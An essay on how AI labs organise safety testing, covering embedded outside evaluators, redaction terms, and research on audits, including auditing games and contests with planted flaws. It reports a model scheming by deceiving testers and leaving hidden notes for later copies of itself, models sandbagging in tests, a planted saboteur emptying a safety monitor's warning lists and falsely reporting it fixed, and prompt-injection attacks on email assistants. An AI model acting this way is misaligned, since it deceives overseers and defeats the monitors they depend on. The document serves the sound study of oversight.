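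SB 53 is too new for anyone to judge its effect, and it doesn't pay whistleblowers. The best evidence for whistleblower laws comes from ones that do. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large US corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41% of those in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries. In healthcare, the government is often the customer, and whistleblowers can receive a share of the money it recovers.

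Labs could also stop tying testers' pay to launches. European banking rules already require banks to pay risk and compliance staff for meeting their own objectives, regardless of how the business they check performs. The case for doing the same at AI labs rests on reasoning rather than evidence. A lab would also find it hard to do completely, because many employees own shares or options that gain value when a launch goes well, even if their performance reviews don't mention it. Changing what earns a bonus would be easier. Mitigation engineers' bonuses could depend on how often their mitigations fail against attacks withheld from them, and red teamers' bonuses on the share of their findings that other people can reproduce.

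Rotation between teams has the least support. A red teamer who has spent six months repairing models will probably write more useful reports, and new people may try attacks that the old team had stopped considering. But the interviews in China suggest that close knowledge of the defences makes attacks more predictable, so an engineer who moves straight to the red team may bring the defenders' assumptions along. An evaluator who joins the mitigation team could bring knowledge of the withheld attacks, which that team is not supposed to have. The evaluation team would need to replace those attacks before the move.

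## Bringing in evaluators from outside the lab

Outside evaluators escape some of these pressures, because the lab doesn't decide their promotions and their bonuses don't depend on the launch. They may also have a different idea of what could go wrong. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR pointed out that the argument had missed the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before it could do all of it. People who have already agreed on what to worry about are less likely to notice such a gap.

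Some outsiders have expertise that few labs employ. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version of the model that never refuses and to judge how much the model would help a novice, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Outsiders who are free to publish can also give the public an assessment that doesn't come from the company selling the model.

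Outside evaluators usually lack time, access and knowledge of the lab's safeguards. Apollo Research, for example, had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. An outsider who hijacks the email assistant may not know that a monitor holds back every message to a new address, or may spend a week rediscovering a weakness that the red team has already reported. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on what surrounds the model, such as whether the lab's monitors cover every place where staff use it.

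In September 2026, the chief executives of several labs promised to host embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. That should help with all three shortages, but it also makes the evaluators rely more on the company they are judging.

### Five parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and not in another, so it helps to separate five parts:

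- **Selection:** who chooses the evaluator, and the individuals it sends
- **Payment:** who pays, and whether the money could stop after an unwelcome report
- **Access:** what the evaluator can see, and who can take that access away
- **Scope:** who decides which questions to investigate
- **Publication:** who decides what the public reads, and when

An outside evaluator can test a public chatbot through a customer account with almost no help from the lab, and can publish whatever they find. To test an unreleased model, they have to sign a confidentiality agreement. To examine training records and talk to engineers, they need a badge, a company laptop and the lab's continued goodwill, and by then most of what they know is confidential. Evaluators with more access therefore depend more on the lab, which could withhold that access next time.

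In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the conflict-of-interest rules in AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for outside evaluations, can't stop evaluators from worrying that a harsh report will keep them from being invited back. Bak-Coleman also criticizes the standard's employment check for missing recent jobs at the lab and pending offers from it. An evaluator about to join the lab at four times their current salary would have an obvious reason to write a favorable report.

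Personal ties can also affect an outside evaluator's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. He argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard for accountants, and that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, though banks can't remove those supervisors.

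Keeping evaluators at a distance doesn't make them independent either, because an outsider who sees only the lab's summary has to rely on what the lab put in it. A better answer is to give evaluators deep access on terms the lab can't easily change. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. It also asks labs not to use evaluators that have other significant business with them. It doesn't ask labs to let anyone else choose the evaluator, which seems to me the largest omission.

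### The agreements of autumn 2026

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six evaluators have this access and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

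Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company brings in outside evaluators. It wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. So it lets outsiders examine the material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Each has its own subject:

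- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
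- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four, and must approve the individuals whom Transluce sends |
| Payment | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace. METR has traditionally declined fees for evaluations | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI's general practice is to offer outside assessors payment that doesn't depend on results |
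| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessor |
| Scope | Broad. Amodei's pledge covered safety commitments, incidents, and the alignment of models and training | A set subject for each. METR chooses its own priorities within one training run |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

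Anthropic's arrangement is stronger on access and scope. The two arrangements are about equally weak on selection, since each lab picked its own examiners. METR works with both companies, which makes it less dependent on either but also shows how few organisations can do this work.

Anthropic looks worse on payment when its other evaluators are included in the comparison. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that it acknowledged in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports that view. Accenture also earns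 money by helping businesses adopt AI, including Anthropic's models, so it would have trouble meeting the condition about other business in the open letter published the same day as the announcement.

Goodfire is a doubtful case too. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

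Most criticism of OpenAI's programme concerns access. In September Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit's own access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

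OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most important for the claims they were assessing.

There is a reasonable case for a narrow scope, because six weeks is enough to answer little more than one question properly. But labs also miss things that fall between subjects. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board weeks before the leaders in charge of incident response did. An assessor who could read internal messages might have connected the two groups, but one who was there to review alignment evaluations probably wouldn't have heard about the message board.

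### Redactions and delays

On November 5, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

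That is a plausible reason, since a description of how a leading lab does research faster would be useful to its rivals. With the material redacted, though, readers have to trust METR. That might matter less if the evidence were clear-cut, but much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both quite uncertain what to make of it, and other experts might have read it differently.

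The companies redacted much less of importance from an earlier METR exercise that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from marked exceptions, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This fits the idea that evaluators who see more can share a smaller part of what they see. But the two studies had different subjects, and research speed is unusually sensitive.

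METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI as essential. Without such a right, readers couldn't tell a complete report from one with important evidence removed.

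According to the account Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule should keep gossip and honest mistakes out of a public report. But an engineer who tells Apollo about a skipped test can expect management to hear about it, and some engineers may be unwilling to take that risk a few weeks after three safety researchers lost their jobs.

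*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This is sensible for a working attack, because nobody should publish the hidden line that steals payslips while it still works. A criticism of the lab's procedures gives attackers much less to use, so the case for delaying it is weaker. Either delay needs an end date, like Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Under the open letter, redactions are acceptable only as part of a time-limited process.

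The most serious restriction in the Transluce agreement is that Transluce can't publish any results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If a model behaved so badly that OpenAI never released it, the public might never learn what Transluce had found, even if OpenAI's staff were using the model every day. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so at least some people with authority over the chief executive will know about them.

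These terms are still better than the ones OpenAI published a year earlier. Those sample contracts required outside testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and classed results from unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. Under the newer terms, Transluce has editorial control over its report and can publish a list of the access it asked for and didn't get.

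### What outsiders have caught before release

In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they didn't intend. The model deceived people so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version to customers or inside the company. The model also sometimes tried to undermine its developers' intentions, for example by leaving hidden notes for later copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

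Anthropic published the advice in its system card for Claude 4 and released a later version of the model in May 2025. It said the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, and that its own staff had noticed this separately and had since mitigated it. Anthropic believed this willingness explained much of what Apollo had seen, since many of the tests told the model to pursue a goal at any cost.

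The case is good evidence for giving outsiders early versions, because Anthropic still had time to change the model. It is weaker evidence that Apollo's advice caused the change, since Anthropic already knew about the main problem. The system card also doesn't report that Apollo retested the released version, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's own tests of the fix.

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety and misalignment tests on models the other had already released (OpenAI, 2025). According to VentureBeat, reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks well, and OpenAI's o3 came out as better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also helped with simulated misuse more readily than Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, in up to 70%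 of cases on one test. This meant they made few mistakes but were less useful.

Rival labs have unusual advantages as evaluators. They have the staff and computing power, know how such models go wrong, and don't need the other company's money. Anthropic argued that one team can't explore all the useful ideas for tests of this kind. A lab might also choose tests that flatter its own models, though Anthropic's favourable result for o3 suggests that this wasn't the main influence on the results. But the exchange came too late to affect the release of any model tested, and a lab would probably be less willing to show an unreleased model to a competitor than to any other organisation.

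No finding by outside evaluators in 2026 appears to have stopped or delayed a launch, at least publicly. The closest case is probably GPT-5.6, where AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI blocked them before release. The August slowdown of Astra began with OpenAI's own tests.

METR's clearest effect in 2026 was on Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR's May review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary of the results. METR would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the report to go on. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign since the release of Claude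 Opus 4.6 that the model could automate research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report.

The next review had a similar result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, almost four months after that date. Anthropic can use it for later decisions, but it came too late for the company to act on the early warning in July.

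### Dividing the tests between insiders and outsiders

An outsider with six weeks can't repeat everything a lab does, so they should prioritize tests that could decide the release and that depend on small choices, such as how many attacks to try and what counts as a failure. The outsider should write new test cases and use a different scorer, because rerunning the lab's own script would mostly show that the script works. Even a small set of new cases, like the withheld emails in the retest, could show before the launch that a repair hasn't generalized.

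Outsiders should design their own tests wherever the lab's habits are likely to be the problem. This includes looking for attacks nobody at the lab has seen and dangers the lab has no category for, and testing the lab's evaluations, which is Transluce's job at OpenAI. Internal teams can supply a list of known weaknesses so the outsiders don't waste time on them, but ideally only after the outsiders have written down their first guesses.

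Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that labs make specific safety claims and outside evaluators try to disprove them. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This approach gives both sides something definite to argue about and commits the lab to a position before testing starts. Its weakness is that nobody checks for problems the lab didn't think to make a claim about. Before April 2025, OpenAI might well have offered claims about deception and hallucination but none about flattery. Evaluators should therefore have some time with no assigned subject.

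Sometimes it makes more sense for outsiders to only review the lab's evidence. Before releasing gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain them to become dangerous in biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the big labs have the computing power and skills to run these experiments, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with outside assessors over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It changed the final retraining process in response to their comments. OpenAI also recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others, which other labs could do with almost no extra work.

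Reviewers need the raw results, the failed runs and the list of tests that the lab planned but didn't finish. Someone who saw only the summary of Anthropic's staff survey would have had little chance of spotting the missing answer. Reviewers also need to be able to ask for another experiment when an answer looks odd.

Most of the day-to-day work, such as repairs and weekly attacks on early versions, has to stay inside the lab. An outsider who helps with a repair can be very useful, as Goodfire may prove to be at OpenAI, but somebody else should judge whether the repair worked.

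Outside evaluators also need to be there when something goes wrong. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Labs now release models so often that quarterly reports will still come too late for many launches. A short note before a release decision will be more useful than a thorough report months later, so evaluators could send an unredacted note to the executives who decide and to the board's safety committee, then publish the full report afterward.

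## Studies that compare testing arrangements

Most arguments about how to arrange a lab's tests rest on reasoning or on single cases. Better evidence comes from studies that varied who did the testing, what the testers could see or how they were paid, and measured the results. Only a few such studies exist, and some of the best are from fields other than AI.

### Why nobody knows a lab's catch rate

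Knowing the catch rate, the share of a model's dangerous flaws that a lab finds before release, would settle many of these arguments. Public records don't include the number of dangerous flaws a lab found or the total number the model had, so no one can calculate the rate from them.

Labs choose which successes to describe. Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deploying an early Claude Opus 4, but labs usually don't publicize a flaw that a red teamer finds and an engineer fixes within a day. Some failures also take much longer to discover than others. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, while one of Anthropic's break-ins during hacking tests went undiscovered for about seven months.

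Flaws that nobody has noticed can make a lab's catch rate look higher than it is. If a lab describes 12 flaws it caught and users later report 3 more, the rate appears to be 80%, but if the model has another 30 unnoticed flaws, the true rate is 12 out of 45, or 27%. It is also unclear what counts as one flaw, since a hidden instruction in white text and the same instruction in pale grey could be one flaw or two.

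Labs could estimate how many flaws their testers have missed by borrowing a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose an internal red team finds 20 flaws, an outside evaluator working separately finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The red team found 10 of the evaluator's 15, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the flaws, there are 30 in total (20 × 15 ÷ 10). The two lists contain 25 different flaws, so the testers have missed about five.

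The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, testers read the same papers and try the same attacks, and some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Both problems make the teams' lists of flaws overlap too much, so the estimate will usually be too low. A lab could treat it as a rough minimum.

Researchers can also plant flaws in a model, so that they know what an auditor should find. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) planted flaws in 32 medical prediction models and had a language model look for them using only the predictions. The language model found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, but it also reported many problems that were not confirmed when checked. A catch rate means little without the number of false alarms, because an auditor who calls every model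 faulty will catch every flaw.

### Contests with planted flaws

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a concealed flaw, and people who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. The best-known example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Four human teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit mistakes in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned from its training text that reward models give this higher scores. It had also learned to hide this behavior.

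A study with four teams can show whether people are able to find such a flaw, but not how much a particular kind of access helps, because each team's result changes the success rate by 25 percentage points. One unusually skilled team could reverse any ranking.

An AI agent can attempt the same challenge many more times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent won 42% of the time, though summaries of the work give a figure of 13% under standard settings. Another agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

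Success also depends on how the flaw got into the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from one that anyone can download, but did not run a new contest. Two techniques that make a model write as someone other than the assistant had revealed something about the flaw in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original, but they almost never worked on the copy. Auditors of a real model wouldn't know which of the two it resembled.

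### A contest the auditors lost

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest run by Britain's AI Security Institute to detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test. A team of three or four people built five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team of the same size had to work out which ones. The institute says both teams were internal.

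The builders made the task difficult by training the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's real mistakes and giving two of the harmless models suspicious habits, such as overusing double negatives. One sandbagging model, Oak, did badly on hacking tasks when its tool descriptions had the usual four-space indentation, but performed at its full ability when they had two-space indentation.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could question the models, read transcripts and examine the models' internal activity, but they couldn't train the models. They judged only one of the five correctly, and it was one of the two sandbagging models. They suspected all three harmless models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagging model.

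In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example brought back Cedar's hidden ability, and they changed their minds about it. They also became less suspicious of one harmless model, but lost confidence in their correct judgement of Oak. Their final score was two out of five, slightly worse than chance.

The same people studied the same models twice and had more time in total by the end, so this is not a clean comparison of two levels of access. They also ran out of time before trying the new method everywhere. Later analysis suggested that a few more training runs would probably have corrected two of their three remaining mistakes. Taylor and colleagues don't claim to have measured a detection rate. With two correct answers out of five, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 85%.

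In the contest, training on one correct example restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it was an unreliable way to tell which ones were. But an evaluation team that mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need to know whether it was hiding anything, so the team could do this training before every test of dangerous abilities.

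### A human auditor and an automated one

A test of Anthropic's own methods went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two that were not saboteurs. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the service was fixed.

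An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. The agent's own report and average scores clearly pointed to only one of the three saboteurs.

The agent's notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this detail was lost when the agent combined thousands of notes into a summary, because all five models also misbehaved in other ways. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The people who decide whether to release a model usually see a summary too, so this is fairly direct evidence for showing them the worst cases in full.

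The saboteurs were easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide. Bowman was also just one auditor, and an author of the study. The agent would have caught all three saboteurs without help if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones. The result shows that the audit can catch saboteurs like these, but not how well it would work against models trained to hide.

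### What extra access adds

The largest comparison of access uses an AI agent as the auditor. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, across 56 models. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
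|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |

More access sometimes made the agent perform worse. Tools for examining or changing a model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on an easier group of models, but made almost no difference on a harder group. The agent sometimes barely used a good tool, couldn't separate useful signals from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. An outside evaluator who receives a model's weights but has little time or experience with them might have the same trouble.

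The transcripts from the other auditor lowered the overall success rate but helped with some behaviours. The agent recognised a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, up from 17 without them. Its successes on a behaviour involving animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. An audit that used both methods separately might therefore catch more than a better version of either one.

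These rates could be out of date, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. They also don't measure false alarms, since all 56 models had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses were not penalised.

Labs can also give auditors the material that surrounds a model. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Its tests became harder to tell from real use, and their realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating it found didn't change significantly. Even so, *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that an automated auditor's results can be sensitive to the context it receives, so labs should record what they tell it.

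The contests resemble a lab's work more closely than the other studies do, but hidden flaws occur at a different rate in real releases. In the contests with five models, two or three had a hidden flaw. Suppose only 1 real model in 100 had one, and an audit caught 90% of the flawed models but also wrongly flagged 10% of the models without one. About 11 of every 12 alarms would be false, and staff would soon stop believing them.

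The contests also end with the auditor's verdict. At a lab, somebody still has to put that verdict in the release report and persuade an executive to act on it. A lab could test this by secretly planting a flaw in a model due for review and checking whether the people who decide on its release learn of it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor who finds a problem may also have reasons not to report it. The best evidence on this comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year trial with the state pollution regulator at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India.

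Under the existing rules, each plant hired and paid a private firm to measure its pollution. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. This was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably hadn't taken them. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random and changed the rules for them in four ways.

| | Ordinary plants | Plants under the new rules |
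|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | From the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | From a central fund, 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees that depended on accuracy |

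To check how honest the ordinary audits were, the researchers also had the colleges recheck a sample of the ordinary plants. The auditors reported airborne particles above the legal limit at 7% of these plants, while the rechecks found them above it at 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to comply but not so low that they looked too good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

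The new rules made such false reports about 80% less likely. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how much readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants with the new ones, so better incentives changed how the same firms behaved.

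The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got all the changes together and there were too few plants to test each one separately. The changes also depend on one another. A central fund does little good if the plant can still choose the most lenient auditor, and the fee has to cover the measurements for random assignment to help much. When accuracy pay started in the second year, reported pollution rose sharply at the plants with the new rules. That suggests accuracy pay had a separate effect, but it started at all of those plants at once, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the rise.

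Gujarat's regulator later adopted much of the scheme. It approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also attributes the reform to the trial's results.

The trial is a good reason to worry about AI labs choosing their own evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. Labs could instead pay into a common fund and be assigned evaluators at random. But only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, whereas 42 audit firms worked in the trial's first year, so random assignment would often send the same evaluators back to the same labs.

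Rechecks would be easier to copy. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests, without the first knowing which ones. This works only for tests whose results someone else can reproduce. Two colleges measuring the same chimney ten days apart can expect similar readings, but biologists may disagree about whether a model's advice would help a novice make a weapon.

AI evaluators also seem less likely to invent results than Gujarat's auditors were, so a similar reform would probably have less dishonesty to correct. The reform might not change what labs do, either. Gujarat's regulator could close plants, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity at nearly a tenth of them, so plants had a strong reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly. A lab often faces no such penalty after an honest but unwelcome report.

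### Team structure and failures in Windows Vista

Microsoft has studied how the organisation of its engineers relates to software failures. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) examined 3,404 program files from Windows Vista, with more than 50 million lines of code.

They suspected that a file would be less reliable if many people in different parts of the company had worked on it. Thirty-two engineers form 496 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and any pair could have a misunderstanding. The researchers calculated eight measures for each file, including how many engineers had changed it, how many of those had left the company, and whether one manager's staff had made most of the changes. They used two thirds of the files to build a statistical model and the rest to test whether it could predict which files would be prone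 to failure in the six months after release.

The researchers compared the organisational measures with five other, more conventional ways of predicting failures. They judged the predictions by precision, the share of warnings that turned out to be right, and recall, the share of failure-prone files that got a warning.

| Basis for the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
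| How much the code had changed | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Links to other code | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| How much of the code the tests had run | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

About 86% of the files that the organisational measures flagged were prone to failure, and the measures flagged 84% of all failure-prone files. Predictions based on test coverage were right almost as often when they flagged a file, but they missed nearly half of the failure-prone files.

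The last row, the number of bugs found before release, may matter most to an AI lab. Of the six measures, it had the lowest precision in predicting failures after release. A long list of bugs can mean bad software or good testers. An executive who sees 40 red-team findings for one model and 10 for another should be equally careful about concluding that the second is safer.

The organisational result is only a correlation. Microsoft may have put more engineers on the parts of Windows that were already difficult. One of the eight measures was the number of edits to a file, which the researchers also used in their measure of code changes, so some of the measures' success may have little to do with organisation. All the data came from one product. Two of the researchers worked for Microsoft, though in a research division outside the Windows group.

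The study somewhat supports having one clear owner for each component. It doesn't show where a red team should report, because it measured the people who wrote the code, not those who tested it. A lab could run a similar analysis on its filters, monitors and test environments, since engineers build these much like other software. Nagappan and colleagues suggest that 30 engineers and three levels of management are enough for such an analysis. Analyzing the model itself this way would be much harder, because no single file controls whether it follows an instruction hidden in an email.

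### Independent checks of NASA's software

Independent verification and validation is the nearest equivalent in ordinary software to a separate evaluation team. A group outside the development team checks the work throughout a project. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) outlines a NASA-funded study to test supporters' claims that this approach finds faults earlier, speeds up repairs and makes the product more robust.

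In an earlier study, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory tried independent verification on two medium-sized flight dynamics software projects and compared them with two similar past projects. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* concludes that the extra team neither helped the overall process nor improved the product. Four projects are too few to settle the question, and the older ones may have had better staff or easier problems.

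An experiment at Virginia Tech made a better comparison between two groups that built software from the same requirements, only one of which had an independent verification team. *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996) links the verification team to earlier discovery and faster removal of faults. But with only one group in each condition, the difference could reflect the groups' abilities.

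It is even harder to tell whether the extra team is worth its cost. *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) examined this question for software that NASA used on the day of a Space Shuttle launch. Any such calculation requires an estimate of how much harm each fault would have done if nobody had found it. On a Shuttle, that could range from almost none to the loss of the crew, so one or two faults can determine the whole result. An AI lab would have the same problem if it tried to value its evaluation team based on a year in which the team found 50 minor leaks and one serious route to a weapon.

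The disappointing result at NASA is consistent with the one from Gujarat. Gujarat's auditors lost business if they reported the truth, while NASA's developers presumably wanted their software to work and already tested it carefully. Independence probably matters most when the testers would benefit from a good result. If so, a lab would gain more from independent tests just before a widely anticipated launch than from independent tests of an early prototype.

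NASA's verifiers could also check software against written requirements. An AI lab's evaluation team often has to first decide what counts as a failure, so its findings are easier to dispute.
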